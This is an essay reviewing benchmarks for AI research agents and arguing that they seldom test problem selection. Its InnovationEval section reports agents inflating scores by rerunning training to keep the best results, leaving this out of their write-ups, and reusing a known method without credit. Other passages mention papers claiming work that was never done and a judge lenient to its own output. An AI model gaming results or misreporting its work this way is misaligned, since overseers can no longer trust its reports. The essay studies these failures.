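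A submission fails if it breaks a single rule, so the 114 failures aren't necessarily all fabricated papers. Common violations include mismatches between the paper and the code, and claims about work that the agent never did. Still, a reader couldn't rely on any of these papers without checking the files.

The total of zero is harder to interpret because nobody has published a successful follow-up in any of these directions, so no human result shows that all the conditions can be met. A scientist who asks for a method that beats the existing ones may be asking for something very difficult or impossible. If the scientists' colleagues attempted a few of the tasks, their results would show how demanding the standard is.

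Most of the tasks also lie outside machine learning, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and colour science. Lee and colleagues label only three of the 15 as scientific machine learning, although some of the chemistry and materials tasks involve training models. All 27 submissions to the three labelled tasks failed, but three tasks are a small sample of machine learning research.

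One of the three is unusually open-ended. The agent has to apply a statistical method to "a new domain", which the published summary doesn't name. If the full instructions don't name it either, the agent has to choose the domain itself, which is a small part of choosing the problem.

Lee and colleagues trace many failures to agents checking their own work too leniently, not backtracking enough, or reducing the project's scope without saying so. Kirgis and colleagues saw problems much like the first two, even though the fields and most of the models were different.

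### Experts as graders

Open-ended projects have no answer key, so both evaluations rely on experts. Kirgis and colleagues had experts read the finished papers, while Lee and colleagues had them set the conditions beforehand for an LLM judge to apply.

An expert who reads the finished paper can object to something nobody anticipated, such as the word lists in the personality project. But this takes days per paper, which is one reason the study covers only two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa's notes include a side comment, not meant for a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper." A good paper that took another approach might have received the same comment.

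This bias probably didn't decide the outcome. The main objections concern circular measurement and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, and another expert could check both. Bias would matter much more for a borderline paper.

Blind review by strangers also has problems. NeurIPS twice sent the same submissions to two committees, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

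Experts disagree about proposals as well as finished papers. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. Although it looked for pairs on which people agreed, it estimates that a researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent's score on a test like this can't be much more precise than the judgements it is based on.

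Setting conditions in advance makes grading cheaper and more consistent, but the expert then does some of the framing that the agent would otherwise do. It also doesn't solve the problem of relying on an LLM judge. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own, and received the most passes on integrity. It may have been the most honest agent, or the result may be partly due to leniency towards its own work, which one of the judges in K-Bench showed. A second judge from another developer would help distinguish between these explanations.

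### InnovationEval: matching a method the agent has never seen

Another way to grade open work is to compare its measured results with a human discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The agent receives the goal, the starting code and a strong existing method to beat. It has to come up with an idea, build it, test it and decide when to stop.

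The human discovery is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Without internet access, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find an equally good method.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out gains that came from violating the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

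Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Results vary by chance from one run to the next, so this raises the reported score even if the method is useless. With five runs, the best score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The bird researcher also planned five runs of each program, but intended to average them, which would reduce the influence of chance.

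The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or relied on existing work. Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought that both projects had succeeded.

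Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. Knowing the idea was not enough for these agents, which fits the results from ResearchGym's runs with hints.

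InnovationEval's main weakness is that it uses a single discovery, chosen after it had succeeded. Many human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to find a method as good as SDPO, and their failures don't become famous papers. The 15% figure therefore measures an agent against a successful human project, not a typical one. The test will also soon stop being useful, because newer models are likely to have been trained on the target paper.

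### TasteVal: choosing experiments without writing code

TasteVal, a benchmark that tests one kind of scientific judgement separately, complicates one possible interpretation of these results, which is that agents are good at engineering but poor at scientific judgement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it tests only the last two. The model or person being tested acts as the Researcher and describes experiments in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't gain an advantage by being a better programmer.

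Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret but publish an extra one as an example. The Researcher must choose training text for a small language model from a pool of web pages in nine languages. The model trains on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and its score is its average prediction error across the languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. In the sample first experiment, every language gets an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, so the model trains on the same Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher then decides what to try next, such as filtering out low-quality pages or giving Zulu a smaller share.

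Each attempt has 40 hours on one GPU, and the score depends on how quickly the Researcher makes progress. If the best human expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain result and a model needs 20, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the result. The 24 human experts were divided among eight tasks, with at least two on each, and the model is compared with the best expert attempt at each task, so each comparison is with the best of a small group. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were paid to read up on the field first, but they couldn't use AI to design their experiments.

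This is evidence that agents can do more than execute other people's plans. Opus 5.5 wrote no experimental code, and the experts worked with the same Coder, so its lead must come largely from choosing experiments and learning from them. The division of labour doesn't seem to distort the results much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job alone and 0.84 when it directed the Coder.

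A multiplier of 2.3 can reflect a much smaller difference in final results, because progress usually slows down towards the end of a project. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to a final score in 10 hours and spends another 30 on the rest. A model that is always just over 5% ahead would match the expert's final score after 10 hours, for a multiplier of 4. This may help explain why the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

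The agents also had some of the weaknesses seen elsewhere. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the agents' submissions by novelty, and it put none in the top category, which is for methods with a component that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the human submissions reached that category either. About 72% of the human submissions combined known techniques, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a known technique. The result is therefore better evidence of what TasteVal's tasks reward than of whether agents can invent new methods.

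### When the agent has to measure its own progress

Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as the best experts on TasteVal, but the same model wrote the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. One likely reason is that TasteVal scores each submission on validation data that closely resembles the final test, so the Researcher soon finds out if an idea is bad. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too weak.

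Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by hiding the measure of success on four tasks. The agent knew its work would be scored but not how, and it had no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the measure visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

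Opus 5.0 often built its own tests from public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, and those results often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing a test that stands in for the real goal is part of problem framing, and this comparison suggests that models can differ in how well they do it.

FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences presented in November 2026, makes this a standard part of the task. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), an agent gets one of 25 open machine learning problems, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust a model's parameters. It has 12 hours, powerful GPUs, and collections of papers and datasets. It must develop its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them.

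These measures guide the agent's work but don't determine its score. At the end, the benchmark runs the agent's model or method through a hidden, fixed evaluation that its designers chose. The agent therefore has to guess what the designers count as a good result, and it could score lower for choosing a more sensible measure than theirs.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average score, 0.523, and none of the five models reached the "high-performance level" on any problem. Radar Digital doesn't explain how the benchmark sets that level or normalises the scores, so a score of 0.523 doesn't necessarily mean that the model solved half of the problems. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems and records of the agents' work, which should let other researchers check how well the agents' own measures predicted their final scores.

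The table codes all five evaluations. In TasteVal, three stages count as scored together because the Coder does the remaining work the same way for everyone.

| Stage | Shadow evaluation | InnovationEval | Into the Unknown | TasteVal | FrontierML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied, with a possible exception | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Mostly supplied, partly exercised | Supplied | Mostly supplied, partly exercised | Supplied | Partly supplied, partly exercised |
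| Literature review | Exercised | – | Exercised | – | – |
| Method ideation | Scored, through originality | Exercised | Exercised | Scored together with design and analysis | Exercised |
| Experiment design | Scored, through quality | Partly supplied, partly exercised | Partly supplied, partly scored | Scored together with ideation and analysis | Exercised |
| Implementation | Exercised | Exercised | Scored, through the code | Supplied by the Coder | Exercised |
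| Execution | Exercised | Exercised | Scored, through the logs | Supplied by the Coder | Exercised |
| Analysis | Scored, through quality | Exercised | Scored | Scored together with ideation and design | Exercised |
| Reporting | Scored, through clarity | Required, but not part of the score | Scored | – | – |

*rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing which questions an agent would pursue. The agent reads a new paper, proposes five small, cheap experiments, predicts how each will turn out and ranks them. A separate program then attempts all five, which gives an unusually direct check on the agent's choices, since human researchers rarely find out what would have happened in the experiments they decided against. The method works because the experiments are small and the paper has already narrowed what the agent might investigate.

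## The nine stages across all the suites, and why problem selection is missing

In rTaste, as in most of the evaluations described so far, someone else chooses what the project is about before the agent makes any choices. The table codes sixteen suites by the same rule as before. "Sup" stands for supplied, "Ex" for exercised and "Sc" for scored, and two codes in one cell mean the stage is split between the task and the agent.

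| Suite | Selection | Framing | Literature | Ideation | Design | Implementation | Execution | Analysis | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | Sup | Sup | – | Ex | Sup/Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | – |
| MLE-bench | Sup | Sup | – | Ex | Sup/Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | – |
| RE-Bench | Sup | Sup | – | Ex | Sup/Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | – |
| MLRC-Bench | Sup | Sup | – | Ex | Sup/Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | – |
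| PaperBench | Sup | Sup | – | Sup | Sup/Ex | Sc | Sc | Sup | – |
| EXP-Bench | Sup | Sup | – | Sup | Sup/Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | – |
| MLR-Bench | Sup/Sc | Ex | Sup | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc |
| ResearchArena | Sup/Sc | Ex | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc |
| AIRS-Bench | Sup | Sup | – | Ex | Sup/Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | – |
| ResearchGym | Sup | Sup | Ex | Ex | Sup/Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | – |
| ARE-bench | Sup/Sc | Sup/Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc |
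| Shadow evaluation | Sup | Sup/Ex | Ex | Sc | Sc | Ex | Ex | Sc | Sc |
| InnovationEval | Sup | Sup | – | Ex | Sup/Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex |
| Into the Unknown | Sup | Sup/Ex | Ex | Ex | Sup/Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc | Sc |
| TasteVal | Sup | Sup | – | Sc | Sc | Sup | Sup | Sc | – |
| FrontierML | Sup | Sup/Ex | – | Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | Ex | – |

A few cells in the table are judgement calls. PaperBench's analysis stage is coded as supplied here, although it was earlier coded as mostly supplied, and InnovationEval's reporting stage is coded as exercised because the benchmark requires a write-up. The ARE-bench row covers all 75 tasks, but several other rows are based on one example task, such as scalar coupling for MLE-bench.

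### Counting the columns

The second column below counts the suites that score at least part of a stage. The third also includes suites that exercise the stage without scoring it, and the fourth excludes suites that supply part of the stage.

| Stage | Scored | Scored or exercised | Scored or exercised, with nothing supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Problem framing | 1 | 6 | 2 |
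| Literature review | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Method ideation | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| Experiment design | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Implementation | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Execution | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Analysis | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Reporting | 5 | 6 | 6 |

In 14 of the 16 suites, agents have to write code, run it and read the results, but only six suites score execution, which is fewer than score experiment design or analysis. Half of the suites don't score any stage, because they measure only the final result. So the usual complaint that benchmarks concentrate on execution is right about what agents spend their time doing, but wrong if it means that the benchmarks mostly grade execution.

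The suites cover problem selection poorly either way. Only three score part of it, and that count is generous. ARE-bench has checklist items on candidate questions but none on choosing between them, and the judges in MLR-Bench and ResearchArena grade the problem and the method together.

ARE-bench is the only suite that scores any part of framing, but five others require the agent to do some. Among the seven suites from 2023 to 2025, only MLR-Bench requires any framing, compared with five of the nine from 2026. This isn't a fair measure of a trend, because several of the 2026 evaluations were chosen for the table for being open-ended. Still, "almost never" is now too strong for framing, at least among the newer suites.

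Literature review is also near the bottom on both counts, but it has benchmarks of its own.

The table omits benchmarks that test only ideas. Adding IdeaBench, AI Idea Bench 2025, ResearchBench and LiveIdeaBench would make method ideation the stage scored most often, by nine of 20 suites. Problem selection would gain only LiveIdeaBench, whose judges don't rate whether the question matters.

### What other audits count

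Zhang and colleagues compare eight works in a table. Two get a tick for problem identification: the original AI Scientist and the human study of research ideas by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. People or language models judge the output of both. The other six, including Zhang and colleagues' own MLRC-Bench, are scored on measured performance, and none gets a tick for problem identification or experiment design.

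The sixteen-suite table has the same pattern. All nine suites that score measured performance supply the whole problem, and the three suites that leave part of it open all rely on judges.

The two tables disagree on experiment design, mainly because they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues define it as choosing datasets, baselines and metrics, which the organisers of a competition have already done. The coding here also counts choosing which variants to run, so MLRC-Bench gets partial credit. Their table also has a column for the type of code, which lists RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench as requiring changes across a whole code repository and MLE-bench as requiring single files. That difference affects how hard the implementation is, but not who set the question.

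Garikaparthi and colleagues compare 26 benchmarks, 14 of which they class as engineering or reproduction. Their table has a column for creative, open-ended tasks and another for a closed loop between ideas and experiments, but none for who chose the research question. ResearchGym gets a tick in all seven yes-or-no columns even though its agents are given the research goal and the measure of success.

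The two published tables also contradict each other in places. Zhang and colleagues say MLRC-Bench is continually updated, but Garikaparthi and colleagues say it can't be updated. Garikaparthi and colleagues also list MLR-Bench under the heading "Closed-Loop Research" but give it a cross in the closed-loop column. Individual cells in tables like these are hard to rely on because every team has its own definitions and its own benchmark to promote.

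The inventory by Kong and colleagues is useful because they weren't introducing a benchmark of their own. It has 52 entries, with PaperBench listed twice. Coding and experiments is by far the largest group, but its 20 entries make up only 38% of the list. Idea generation has seven entries, literature review has six, and tables and figures also has six. No other group has more than three. The idea generation count overstates how often benchmarks test problem selection, because it includes IdeaBench, AI Idea Bench 2025 and ResearchBench, which start from material that led to a known paper.

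Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without counting. They write that the densest cluster of benchmarks grades the execution of machine learning engineering tasks against an objective measure, and that winning on such a leaderboard "certifies output but not method". The cluster is more mixed than they describe, because it includes MLR-Bench and EXP-Bench, which depend heavily on LLM judges.

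### Why designers fix the question

Benchmark designers who want to grade work automatically have to write the grading program before the agent starts. To do that, they need to know what the agent will hand in and what makes one submission better than another, so they must already have picked a problem and framed it.

Suppose three agents each choose which fault in the bird program to work on. One raises accuracy in the rain by four points, another halves the memory the program needs, and the third discovers that many of the labels for rare species are wrong. These results can't be ranked on a single scale, so a designer who wants a single score has to tell all the agents to work on the same fault.

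Some benchmark designers say they reason this way. Zhang and colleagues focused on later stages to allow objective assessment, because evaluating problem identification and experiment design from a proposal or a finished paper could be subjective. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a language model to record whether each candidate paper's evaluation was objective, and they excluded surveys, theory and analysis papers. Analysis papers often ask why something happens, so excluding them probably removed many projects in which framing the problem was the hard part. Garikaparthi and colleagues call reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding new tasks.

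Judging an idea also takes a long time. Kong and colleagues point out that an idea's value is only weakly observable when someone proposes it, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run. HindSight, for example, needed 30 months of later papers. By the time a benchmark like this produced results, developers would have long since replaced the models it tested. The delay also prevents developers from repeatedly testing and changing a model, as they normally do.

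Experts can give an opinion sooner, but their opinions are noisy. Kong and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.41 between human reviewers' scores. If reviewers' errors are independent, a standard formula gives the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate panels, each with k reviewers:

panel correlation = k × 0.41 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.41)

For panels of three, the usual size at a conference, this is about 0.68. Reaching 0.90 takes 13 reviewers per item. A research question has no results to examine yet, so reviewers may well agree even less about questions than about papers.

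LLM judges are much cheaper. Kong and colleagues report that one of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, correlates with human scores at 0.42, about as well as human reviewers' scores correlate with each other. But human scores are noisy, so matching that level of agreement doesn't make a judge accurate, and in the ResearchArena study the same automatic reviewer barely separated accepted papers from rejected ones.

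The last cause is where tasks come from. At least eight of the sixteen suites take their questions directly from competitions or papers, which gives designers data, code and a human result to compare with. A test of problem selection would also need the questions that the researchers turned down, and papers almost never list those.

A benchmark designer could solve some of these problems by paying for larger panels or asking research groups to record the questions they reject. But more money would not shorten the wait to see what a research question leads to.

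### If people choose the problems

The lack of tests for problem selection may not matter, because people can keep choosing the problems. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anyone who wants this kind of intern can reasonably use benchmarks that supply the question.

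The objection doesn't cover the larger claims about AI research. OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. A perfect score on any of the sixteen suites wouldn't show that OpenAI had succeeded.

Human choices also become a bigger constraint as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose that choosing and framing the problem take 10% of a project's time, and agents do the other 90% ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.10 + 0.90/10 = 19% of the original time, and choosing and framing account for more than half of that. OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

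When agents can carry out projects with little effort, researchers can make up for some bad choices of problem. The bird researcher could have agents work on all three faults and see which project turns out best. But a large laboratory has far more ideas than it has the computing power to test.

### Execution as most of the work

A better objection is that execution is a large part of research, so benchmarks should concentrate on it. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's six-phase scheme: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and high-level planning was still a minimal share in August.

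In November, OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration*, on how much coding agents speed up its research and where they are still unreliable. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate varies a lot with the type of work. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% completion rate for checks on training runs and a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference (running a model after training).

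Agents fail to finish more than half of these tasks, which is a good reason to keep testing execution. The gap between 79% and 25% suggests that one overall score for execution hides large differences, so the benchmarks may test it too coarsely.

OpenAI's figures are not a good reason to leave problem selection out, because OpenAI measures planning by its share of the agents' output tokens, and a decision takes few tokens. The bird researcher's choice of the rain problem fits in a sentence, while her code might run to thousands of lines. A bad choice would still have wasted all of that code. The figures also cover only the work that researchers decided to hand over, as ARE-bench's session logs do.

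The September report also shows that over half of the successful delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might fix a bug or tell the agent that it has been answering the wrong question. OpenAI doesn't separate the two, but doing so would give a rough idea of how much framing people still do during execution.

### Small choices inside a fixed task

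Well-specified tasks also involve some problem selection and framing. An agent that has to raise the bird program's accuracy might find that rain causes most of the errors, decide to work on rain first, and build its own test from recordings made in rain. A bad choice of problem would lower its score.

This objection is partly right, which is why so many cells for experiment design are split. But these choices all serve a goal that someone else set, and the agent soon learns from the score whether they helped. It has no reason to ask whether average accuracy is the right measure, or whether the owners would be better off with a program that reports when it can't hear anything. If it decided the measure was wrong and worked on something better, it would lose points. An agent can therefore become very good at choosing subproblems without anyone learning whether it can judge a goal.

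### Progress that carries over

Models that get better at executing research might also get better at choosing problems. The same general-purpose models have improved at coding, mathematics and writing, so their judgement about research questions has probably improved at least a little. If the two skills improve together, a coding benchmark could be an easier substitute for a test of problem selection.

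The link may not be strong. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as "jagged", performing at expert level on many hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. OpenAI's success rates were 79% on one kind of technical work and 25% on another in the same organisation. Even on PaperBench, o1's code-only scores were only weakly related to its full scores, and choosing a research question differs from coding much more than running the code does.

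A correlation between coding ability and problem selection wouldn't show how well models choose problems. Models that improve at coding might also improve at choosing problems and still choose much worse than an experienced researcher. Finding out would require measuring problem selection directly for at least a few models, so the argument that a test isn't needed depends on results that only such a test could provide.

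### Forecasting which directions pay off

One way to test selection is to ask for predictions. An agent might see two research directions and give the probability, p, that the first will produce more important results over the next two years. A common way to grade this is the Brier score:

score = (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the first direction does better and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. An agent that always gives 80% to the direction it favours scores 0.04 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, so it has to be right more than 65% of the time to do better than always answering 50%.

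ForeSci, a 2026 benchmark on forecasting research directions, suggests that grading the outcome matters. It found agents citing the correct evidence and then forecasting the wrong object of research, which Ding and colleagues describe as a gap between evidence and decisions. A judge who read only the agents' arguments might have given them good marks.

Designers could avoid the two-year wait by using old research directions whose outcomes are known. However, Ding and colleagues warn that tasks drawn from published papers are very likely to be in a model's training data, and that an agent with internet access can look up the answer during the test. The agent could then choose the directions that succeeded without using any judgement.

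Even with clean data, forecasting measures something slightly different from problem selection. Like HindSight, it favours conformity, because a neglected direction has no outcome to score. It also doesn't test whether a question suits a particular group. Noise-resistant recognition might be a promising direction for the field but a poor choice for a researcher who has no recordings made in bad weather.

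### Blind comparison by experts

Experts could instead compare a question from an agent with one from a human researcher, without knowing which is which. If they preferred the agent's question 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference from an even split at the 5% significance level. At half an hour each, these comparisons would take about 100 hours of expert time.

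Experts have to repeat the comparison for each new model, because each one produces new questions, whereas a PaperBench rubric works for every later model. Each rubric took weeks to write, so a single comparison seems like less work, but the repeated comparisons soon add up for a company that tests many versions of a model.

The comparison doesn't measure what happens after the experts choose. In the follow-up to Si's study, AI-generated ideas lost their advantage once people carried them out. Agents may also learn to write questions that experts like. Kong and colleagues describe how Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans using rubrics extracted from existing papers. Human experts preferred the resulting plans 70% of the time, but we can't tell from that rate alone whether the plans were better or the model had learned what a convincing plan looks like. Investigating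 a random sample of the compared questions, including ones the experts rejected, would help, but it would bring back the cost and delay that asking experts avoids.

Experts also share the assumptions of their field. If nearly everyone in bird recognition thinks someone else should deal with rain, a blind panel will reject the rain question no matter who proposed it.

### Hiding the question of an unpublished project

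The shadow evaluation gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers. A stricter version would also hide the questions. The agent would get the research group's data, code, notes and failed experiments from just before the researchers chose their question, and would have to propose what to do next.

In the bird project, for example, the agent would receive the program, its error logs and a year of field recordings, with no mention of rare species, cheap recorders or rain. The first score would measure whether it finds the three faults. For a second score, the agent could rank the faults and give reasons, and the researcher could compare its ranking and reasons with her own. She knows that wet weather spoils weeks of recordings a year, and if this is in the files, the agent should find it and consider it when ranking the faults.

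This proposal is the closest of the three to the decision researchers face, and the only one that uses rejected questions. But it would be hard to prepare fairly, because people who already know the question will tend to keep only the files that matter to it, and that selection can give the answer away. ARE-bench's approach of restoring a folder without tidying it would help, provided the recording began before the researchers chose their question.

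The test would also treat the researcher's choice as correct, so it would penalise good alternatives, as the idea benchmarks do. The researcher might not be the best judge of those alternatives, since she has spent months on rain and doesn't know how the other projects would have turned out. The only way to find out is to run those projects too, as rTaste does with its five small experiments, but with full projects that would mean running three studies to check one decision.
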